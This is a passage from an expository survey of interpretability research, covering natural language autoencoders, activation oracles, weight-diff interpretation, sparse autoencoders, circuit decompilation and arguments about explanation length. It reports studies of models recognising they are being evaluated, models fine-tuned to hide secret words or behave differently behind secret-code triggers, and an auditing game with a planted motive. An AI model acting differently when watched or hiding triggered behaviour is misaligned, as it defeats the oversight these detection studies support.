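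Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues trained new pairs for three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The models and judges differed, so the results don't directly conflict, but neither is evidence that better reconstruction makes the descriptions more truthful.

Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the pair's warm start used descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false, though these usually still quoted the last word correctly. After reinforcement learning, the FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary warm start with sensible summaries on the same model. A judge rated less than 1 percent of the resulting claims as plausible, against about 8 percent for the ordinary version. Text can therefore score highly even when almost all of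 it is false. Training did remove some useless material, however. When every warm-start summary ended with a sentence about destroying Carthage, that sentence soon disappeared from the output, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

Part of the problem may be that the reconstructor has to make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this to "north or south" is informative, but the reconstructor's best guess is the average of the possible directions, which is zero with or without the description. The guess doesn't improve, so the verbaliser gets no reward. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy points roughly north-east, the description improves the guess by ruling out east. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA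 kept most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in false claims.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for an explanation, because a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. Suppose the reconstructor for the overtime network has learned to double whatever number of hours the text mentions. It then returns h = 10 for both "five hours beyond the contract" and "five hours of unpaid leave". Both texts get a perfect score, but the second would mislead a manager about the payroll.

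Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description stating that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to locate the activation. If so, the second part could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that deleting false but related claims hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that a score based on closeness rather than truth would produce the same ranking. All the deleted claims concerned the input text, so the test didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning.

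The editing experiments are better evidence, because the edits might not have changed the target's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiments show a causal connection but think the interpretation remains open. The activation that the researchers changed from "reward" to "penalty" might be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

The same doubt applies to tests of whether Claude recognises that it is being evaluated. According to Anthropic, descriptions of Claude's internal states indicated such awareness on 26 percent of problems in a well-known coding test and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. The rate also fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they altered the model's activations directly. But activations that registered only that a prompt looked artificial could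 produce much of this pattern.

The auditing game is less vulnerable to this objection because the researchers planted the motive and knew the right answer. For a model in ordinary use, nobody knows that answer in advance. Šekrst and Geld propose editing each claim about an activation's role. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the target's activation and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

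There is good evidence that the verbaliser does more than guess at the text the target has received. Torrielli and colleagues used models that others had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever stating it. On prompts that contained none of these words, the model's own secret word appeared in the verbaliser's descriptions at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8 percent. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

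*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) describes a set of tests on Qwen3-8B. One test concerned things the model represents but can't readily report, such as a blog author's age group, a book's period or an essayist's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its activations than from the document itself.

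In another test, a judge had to work out from the description alone whether a misleading mark had caused the model's error. The model answered a series of multiple-choice questions in which a mark showed the right option every time until the last question, where it showed a wrong one. When the model got that question wrong, the researchers removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error. Performance improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and then stopped improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a separate study in which several such tools, including these autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a changed prompt would change the model's behaviour.

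With longer training, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about methods for solving mathematics problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing got better results on most tests by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and from earlier positions, and by briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training. Rewarding true claims throughout training had made the text vague.

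### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* answers a particular question about an activation, such as what language the input is in, whereas a verbaliser describes the activation without a question to specify the topic. Researchers train the oracle on activations paired with questions and known answers, which limits training to cases where they can establish the answer some other way.

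Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalisers into oracles with a little extra training. These did better than an oracle built directly from Claude, but first training a model to repeat the tokens just before an activation took less compute and often worked about as well. Rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's score by 10 percentage points. Oracles also confabulate, and a question can suggest the false answer. An unprompted mention of Russian in a verbaliser's output is therefore stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

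### Describing a change in the weights

*Diff interpretation tuning* works on weights instead of activations. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, use it to describe what *fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller dataset, has changed in a model. The difference between the new weights and the old ones is a lasting part of the model's stored contents. The method works as follows:

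1. Choose a topic, such as basketball, and have another model write answers full of references to it.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on those answers. The topic is now the known answer to the question "What topic were you trained on?"
3. Repeat this for thousands of topics, giving thousands of altered copies.
4. Train one LoRA adapter so that any of these copies answers the question correctly when the adapter is added to it.

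The researchers then added the adapter to altered copies that played no part in its training. In the first test, each copy mentioned its topic only when a prompt began with a secret code, such as "Your SEP code is 432". The adapter was trained on 4,660 copies and tested on another 100. An AI judge scored how closely each answer matched the actual topic, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). With Qwen3-8B, the adapter scored 4.71 without being given the code. Guessing the topic from each copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.82, or 4.72 when the questions included the code.

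In the second test, each copy learned from 100 invented news stories based on one headline, which never appeared in the stories. After training on 8,760 such copies, the adapter scored 4.22 at stating the headline for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for a Gemma model of similar size. Having the copy write a story and then summarising that story scored 3.65 and 4.11, respectively.

These answers are short compared with the changes they describe. Goel and colleagues created the hidden topics with the smallest kind of adapter, which has about 2.7 million numbers for Qwen3-8B, or 44 million bits at 16 bits each. Picking one topic from their list of 7,930 takes 13 bits. The method recovers the most useful 13 bits because the researchers designed each change to have a one-phrase summary, whereas real fine-tuning often changes many behaviours at once.

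The method also has clear failures. An adapter trained on topics scored only 1.25 on headlines for Qwen3-4B, and one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics. The lowest possible score is 1. When fine-tuning had altered all of Qwen3-4B's weights instead of a small added set, the score for hidden topics fell from 4.76 to 2.75, although the Gemma model still scored 4.58. Adapters trained to report the secret code instead of the topic got none of 100 right for any of five models. Goel and colleagues suspect that bringing out a behaviour is easier than working backwards to the input that triggers it.

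Nobody has yet shown that such an adapter can describe an entire model rather than just a recent change to it. It is also unclear whether the adapter reads the altered weights directly or responds to the activations they produce.

### Comparing two models' activations

In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave the original model and a fine-tuned copy the same input, subtracted one activation from the other, and had an existing verbaliser describe the difference.

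This works only if arithmetic on activations corresponds to arithmetic on meanings, so the first test used analogies within a single model. Subtracting "man" from the activation for "king" and adding "woman" should give something like "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations, the expected word appeared in the descriptions 80 to 87 percent of the time at the most informative position, and the subtracted word almost never appeared.

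They then tried to recover secret words from fine-tuned copies, using neutral prompts. The verbalisers succeeded for most copies, often from activations at tokens before the user's message. After further training on differences, descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B named the right word 35.8 percent of the time, up from 9.2 percent, on words left out of that training. For a Gemma model, the rate rose only from 5.9 to 10 percent. The same verbalisers generally worked on lightly altered copies, but reconstruction failed on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had been further trained extensively on code.

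The hardest test used three copies that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Such fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in other areas too. An AI agent tried to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from each method's output, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2.67 with the autoencoder and 3.18 with an activation oracle. It scored 3.55 with a method that needs no training, which converts activation differences into likely words and also adds the differences to the model to observe the effect. It scored 1.80 when it could only ask the two models a few questions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and the agent tended to treat this as the main finding even when the description mentioned financial advice a few words later.

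## Breaking the computation into named parts and programs

Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder cover one activation at a time and often contain false details. Another approach is to take the computation apart, name the parts, and check whether they reproduce the network's output. This has worked almost completely for one small network, and the result fits on a few lines.

### Addition on a circle

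Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer with about 227,000 parameters to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, so the correct output is 130 − 113 = 17. The network soon memorised the 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, and after about 10,000 passes through this data it could also give the correct output for pairs it had never seen.

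The weights showed that the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by adding angles. It uses five circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, each number is k/113 of a full turn further round than the one before, so the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The first weights convert a and b to the sines and cosines of these angles. The middle of the network combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

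cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

The last weights then give every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The αₖ are five fitted constants. For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. With the constants set to 1, three of the possible answers to 70 + 60 get these scores:

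| Frequency k | Answer 17 | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the first circle alone, 25 scores almost the same as 17, because eight steps make nearly one full turn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the use of several circles to this imprecision, which keeps a single circle from separating the right answer from its neighbours.

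The formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. The rest seems to be mostly noise, since replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, but when they removed all the others, its accuracy improved slightly. Specifying which five of the 56 frequencies the formula uses takes about 22 bits, and its constants need only a few more. The network's parameters take up 3.6 million bits at 16 bits each.

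Finding the formula depended on using the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When researchers applied it to networks that had learned multiplication with wraparound, they found a dense mixture of all frequencies and no readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of transform. If the numbers wrap at 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, so multiplying them amounts to adding exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which wraps to 17. A transform suited to this structure showed that the multiplication networks were also adding on circles.

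Even a complete explanation of one network may not apply to others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same addition task.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Language models perform many tasks, and their activations are harder to separate into parts than those of networks trained on a single task. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network represents many more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the same activation.

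Suppose an activation has only two numbers but has to record whether a shift involved overtime, night work or a public holiday. The network can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart. An overtime shift reads 1 along the overtime direction and −0.5 along the other two, and a threshold at zero removes the false readings. If the shift is also at night, overtime and night each read 0.5. If all three features are present, they cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works only if few features occur together, and neither number means anything by itself.

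A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover such features. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is a dictionary entry, and f lists how strongly each entry is active. The function σ sets small values to zero. Training minimises the error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the number of active entries. Researchers then name an entry by examining the texts that activate it, or by changing its strength and observing the effect on the model.

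Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the result as a code for activations. If L entries are active out of D, and the strength of each takes B bits, an activation takes at most about

L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on average for each token. Identifying an active entry takes about 14.6 bits and recording its strength takes 7, so each token takes 65 × (14.6 + 7) ≈ 1,405 bits. The original activation has 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at the same precision.

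The receiver also needs the dictionary, which holds 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The saving offsets this after about 39,000 tokens. The remaining error matters more. This autoencoder recovers 93 percent of the variance, and if the error is spread evenly and follows a bell curve, recording it at the original precision would take another 3,900 bits per token. The total would then be about 5,300 bits per token, almost as many as the original, so the code is short mainly because it omits the error.

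A dictionary can also be too sparse. If it had one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, each text would activate only one entry, but identifying that entry would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied by B instead of adding it. They found a similar trade-off in autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. Very sparse dictionaries stored nearly whole digits, and dense ones stored small fragments. The shortest code used pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

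### What the model loses on reconstructed activations

The usual test of a dictionary is to run the model on x̂ instead of x. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result for an autoencoder with 16 million entries, trained on one layer of GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10 percent of its training. A ten-word label for every entry would add up to 160 million words for this one layer, more than three times the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

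Newer releases cover more layers with smaller dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have 16,000 to 1 million entries, with a target of 10 to 150 active at a time. Google DeepMind (2025) released them in December 2025 for research on safety problems such as jailbreaks.

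The loss in performance varies from layer to layer. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for three Qwen3 models, including some layers of Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-1.7B kept most of its performance when it ran on reconstructions from the first two layers. It lost much more in the next few layers, then less in later ones. Allowing 160 active entries instead of 80 generally helped, but using a larger dictionary didn't always help. For the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, 65,000 entries gave less stable results than 16,000. He and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionary splits stable features into inconsistent fragments.

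Some of the loss may come from the form of the dictionary, which is a list of separate directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that need several dimensions, which such a list may represent badly. The circles in the addition network are an example, since a position on a circle takes two coordinates.

Researchers can also avoid the loss by adding the error back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses 425,984 dictionary entries across 26 layers of a Gemma model and keeps each layer's error as a fixed extra term. The model's output therefore stays exactly the same, but part of it comes from error that nobody has explained. The paper then scores about 10,700 to 31,100 entries for their effect on a single example.

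### Taking the weights apart

Sparse autoencoders identify what activations contain, but not how the weights compute one activation from another. *Parameter decomposition* splits the weights themselves into parts. Versions from 2025 recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, and Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

One method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one direction in the incoming activation and writes to one direction in the outgoing activation. The parts are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded parts should also leave the output unchanged. To enforce this, training uses an adversarial search for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, and adjusts the parts to reduce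 that change.

The finished decomposition has 9,972 parts in use. On average, 205 of them matter for any one token. Many have a clear role. For example, one responds to forms of "to be" and another to the word "it", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". The researchers edited some parts by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

The number of parts seems to depend more on the model than on the settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many parts, the number in use, by a stricter count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the activation-based dictionaries they compared, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size.

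With all parts switched on, the model's loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the needed parts on, it rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for counting a part as needed. This matches the original model after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The parts also withstand only a limited adversarial search. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance wouldn't be desirable, so it remains unclear how much resistance a faithful decomposition should have.

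At ten words per label, the labels for the 9,972 parts would total about 100,000 words, the length of a book. If the number of parts grew in proportion to the number of parameters, which nobody has tested, an 8-billion-parameter model would have about 1.2 million parts and 12 million words of labels. A trillion-parameter model would have about 150 million parts, and their labels would be almost a third as long as English Wikipedia. None of these labels would describe how the parts interact.

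Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, have since decomposed weights in Qwen3-8B into parts. They tied each part to the activation features it reads or writes, which limits the number of possible decompositions. They used the parts to recover a well-studied mechanism that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

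### Networks with few connections

An alternative is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right completion.

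One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The *circuit*, the part of the network that does this, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

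Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. From the circuit diagram, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Across the tasks, circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. But Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they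 changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

With so few connections, individual weights may be meaningful. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this by setting one weight at a time to zero and recording where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function to describe those places, such as words near "called" or "shouted". The function passed if restoring the weight only where the function applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 percent.

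On new text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. A function that passes specifies when a weight matters but does not fully describe what the weight does.

### From weights to source code

The overtime network could be written as one line of code: payment = 30 × max(0, hours worked − contract hours). For transformers, researchers use RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into weights, and researchers built early decompilers to do the reverse. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) generated random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a model on the pairs of programs and weights to recover the code. It applied the model only to networks that had been compiled from readable programs.

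Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, decompiled small transformers that had learned from examples in the ordinary way. Their method has two steps:

1. Translate the whole transformer into a program with the same output. The translation is exact if a step that rescales the activations can be replaced with a simpler linear one.
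2. Remove every line that has little effect, and replace learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "select the previous token" where possible.

The first program can be enormous because it follows every path through the layers separately. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a text, it had 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model. The second step shortened both programs to three lines, which calculate how often each character occurs, use the frequencies as scores and output the character with the highest score. Another program sorts numbers by repeatedly looking for the smallest number larger than the last one.

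Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program made the same predictions as the model on at least 90 percent of test inputs. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a model also handled inputs longer than those it was trained on. They also succeeded on 9 of the 14 artificial languages with simple grammars that models had learned this well. They failed on all six tasks and languages where no model handled longer inputs. They think those models may have learned a collection of shortcuts that no short program can express.

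They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. A language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. One candidate is a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Researchers have found this mechanism in real language models, and it matches a program that Huang and colleagues extracted for copying text.

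### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

All these methods rely on a person recognising what a part does, which may be impossible if the network has learned something that no person knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn such knowledge from examples.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones, and looked for a direction v in which the preferred continuation scored at least as high at every step:

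v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse).

The researchers treated each of these directions in AlphaZero's activations as a possible concept and chose chess positions that illustrated it. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from those positions, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because activations from human games could represent them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

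Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

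Together the four grandmasters went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. With so few players and puzzles per concept, differences in puzzle difficulty could explain part of the gain. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves could have tested this, but the experiment had none. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

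In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. This made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

The method produces example positions but no written description of a concept. Schut and colleagues tried to describe this one themselves, writing that it "seems to exploit tactical motifs" to achieve longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They acknowledge that it may not be clear what their two example positions have in common.

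## Whether an explanation can be shorter than the model and still accurate

The formula for the addition network is far shorter than the network's file and reproduces most of what the network does. Some researchers doubt that large language models have such an explanation, because anything short enough to read would leave out too much. Whether they are right depends on how much error a reader can accept and how one measures the length of the model and its explanation.

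### The complexity gap theorem

Rao treats a model and its explanation as two functions, f and g, with Kolmogorov complexities K(f) and K(g) (the lengths of their shortest programs). An explanation counts as interpretable if K(g) is at most some limit k, which stands for how much a person can take in. Rao then defines two quantities:

- The *explanation error* ε(k) is the smallest error that any explanation with K(g) ≤ k can have.
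- The *explanation complexity* κ(δ) is the smallest limit k that allows an explanation with an error of at most δ.

The error can be either the average over the inputs that occur in practice or the largest error on any input.

According to the complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f), then g differs from f on at least one input. If g matched f on every input, the two would be the same function. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(g) could not be smaller than K(f). An explanation that matches the model on every input therefore needs at least K(f) bits.

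The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of K(f). It uses no facts about neural networks or people.

### What the theorem rules out

K(f) is the complexity of the function, which can be far less than the size of the file. The addition network's weights take up 3.6 million bits. If we count only the network's final answer as its output, the function is the remainder of a + b after division by 113, which fits on one line of code, and the theorem rules out only explanations shorter than that line. If we count the full list of scores as the output, an exact explanation also has to reproduce the noise in them, which may take many more bits.

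The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation is wrong for at least one input. Rao claims that every explanation simpler than the model has a positive average error, but this is false if the inputs it gets wrong never occur. "The output is 30 dollars for every hour over 40" is wrong for part-timers, but its average error is zero at a firm where everyone has a 40-hour contract. Rao accepts a version of this point, and argues that an explanation for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one for all inputs.

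A short program isn't necessarily readable, as AlphaZero's training recipe showed. A telephone directory, on the other hand, is easy for anyone to use, even though it has a high Kolmogorov complexity because nothing much shorter would reproduce the numbers. Rao's limit k would exclude the directory and admit the recipe. Rao's argument that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error also relies on this limit, so its conclusion depends on how well program length measures readability.

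Even a function with no pattern can be explained in less space than its full table of outputs if some errors are acceptable. Suppose f assigns a random yes or no to each of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. A program that stores three quarters of the table and answers "no" to everything else would be wrong on about half of the remaining quarter, or one input in eight. Rao therefore overstates the limit by saying that an explanation even slightly shorter than the full table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao's proof works only for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length.

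Rao also considers functions whose output changes no faster than some fixed rate. One can describe such a function by dividing the inputs into small cells and recording one output for each. For the overtime network, with both inputs between 0 and 80 hours, keeping every payment within 10 dollars takes cells 20 minutes wide, which makes 240 × 240 = 57,600 cells. With ten inputs and equally narrow cells, there would be about 6 × 10²³. Rao concludes that explanations get exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows, but this can apply only to the hardest functions of this kind. The overtime rule gives every payment exactly in one line, and a constant function, which also meets Rao's condition, has a short explanation however many inputs it has.

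### A rule and a list of exceptions

Most useful explanations fall between a single rule and a full table. Suppose a larger payroll network accepts 65,536 input combinations and returns one of 1,024 payments for each. Each payment takes 10 bits, so the full table takes 655,360 bits.

Now suppose the overtime rule takes 200 bits to state and is right for all but 1,000 combinations. Of these exceptions, 600 follow a holiday rule that takes another 100 bits. The other 400 have no pattern. Listing each of them takes 26 bits, with 16 to identify the combination and 10 for the payment.

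| Explanation | Length | Wrong combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime rule | 200 bits | 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Overtime and holiday rules | 300 bits | 400 (0.6%) |
| Both rules and half the exceptions | 5,500 bits | 200 (0.3%) |
| Both rules and all the exceptions | 10,700 bits | 0 |
| Full table | 655,360 bits | 0 |

In Rao's terms, ε(300) is at most 0.6 percent and κ(0) is at most 10,700 bits. The exact explanation is 61 times shorter than the table, but almost all of it covers 400 rare cases. Many readers would be happy with the 300-bit version.

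An auditor might not be satisfied with an explanation that has a low error rate. If the explanation omits one combination that pays 1,000 dollars for no work, the error rate rises by less than 0.002 percentage points, yet that combination may be the only thing about the network that the auditor needed to find out. Because the error rate counts all mistakes equally, a good explanation for a particular reader may use its bits on different exceptions from those that lower the average error most.

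### The case against short explanations

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suggest that most large networks have no short, accurate explanation. They compare noughts and crosses with Go. The first has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Centuries of instruction books have not reduced Go to a manageable set of rules, and any small set leaves out a lot that would help a player improve.

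Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that recognise images or use language to be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that can't be worked out from a principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network has to store such facts. Lillicrap and Kording also cite experiments in which researchers could not easily shrink image-recognition networks below about 100,000 parameters, or 1.6 million bits at 16 bits each. People couldn't read the smaller networks either.

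The code that trains such a network can be under 100 lines long. Lillicrap and Kording therefore argue that the compact, understandable part is the learning rule, the network's architecture and the training objective. A researcher who knows these can build a network for a new task, which can't be done with only the weights of an old one.

This is a good argument for teaching students how training works, but it is less helpful to someone judging a particular network. The same training code could produce a network that pays overtime correctly or one that underpays part-timers, depending on the training records. Lillicrap and Kording present their main claim as a conjecture, and they allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing what trained networks do.

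Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument about length in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short explanation existed, they argue, developers could probably replace the model with something far simpler.

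An explanation of a small network, such as the one for addition, can sometimes be shorter than the network and still accurate. No paragraph could contain all the facts a language model may hold, so a full explanation of one would be long. As with a library, that length is a problem mainly if there is no index, or if understanding any one part requires reading all the others.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about safety is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the cases in which systems do damage, so an explanation that omits them to save space is least reliable where people need it most. Hendrycks and Hiscott give several examples of explanations that seemed to work until someone changed the test. One neuron in the language model BERT appeared to respond to a single kind of sentence, but with a different dataset it responded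 most strongly to other kinds. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

They recommend starting from larger patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracing every molecule. In their preferred method, *representation engineering*, researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them to change a model's behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording had been sceptical of such analogies, at least for brains. A few variables such as temperature and pressure can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole history. Both essays agree that a full account of every component would be too long to read, but they disagree about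 whether anything shorter would still work for complicated tasks.

### How much of the performance an explanation has to cover

One way to test an explanation is to replace part of a model with it, measure how much of the model's performance remains, and compare that with the result of using a crude substitute, such as the part's average output. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between researchers, contains a long argument about what score would be good enough.

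One participant thought an explanation of a large model would need to account for about 99 percent of the model's performance. By a rough calculation, an explanation of GPT-4 that accounted for less than 98 percent of its performance would predict text no better than GPT-3.5. Simple knowledge of grammar and common words accounts for most of any language model's performance, so an explanation could account for 90 percent of GPT-4's performance and still omit everything that makes it better than GPT-3.5, including whatever might make it dangerous.

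Existing explanations fell far short of that. The other side's best example was one attention head in GPT-2 Small that mostly lowers the probability of repeating words from earlier in the text. This description accounted for 77 percent of the head's effect, and a more specific version accounted for 30 to 40 percent.

The more optimistic participant replied that GPT-4 may get a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being 1 percent better everywhere, and that researchers could study those things directly. Some of the lost performance may also come from the test itself, since replacing one part of the model gives the rest inputs it never received in training. A low score alone can't show whether the explanation missed something important or the test caused the loss, so it is a reason to look at what is missing.

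### A manual as long as the model

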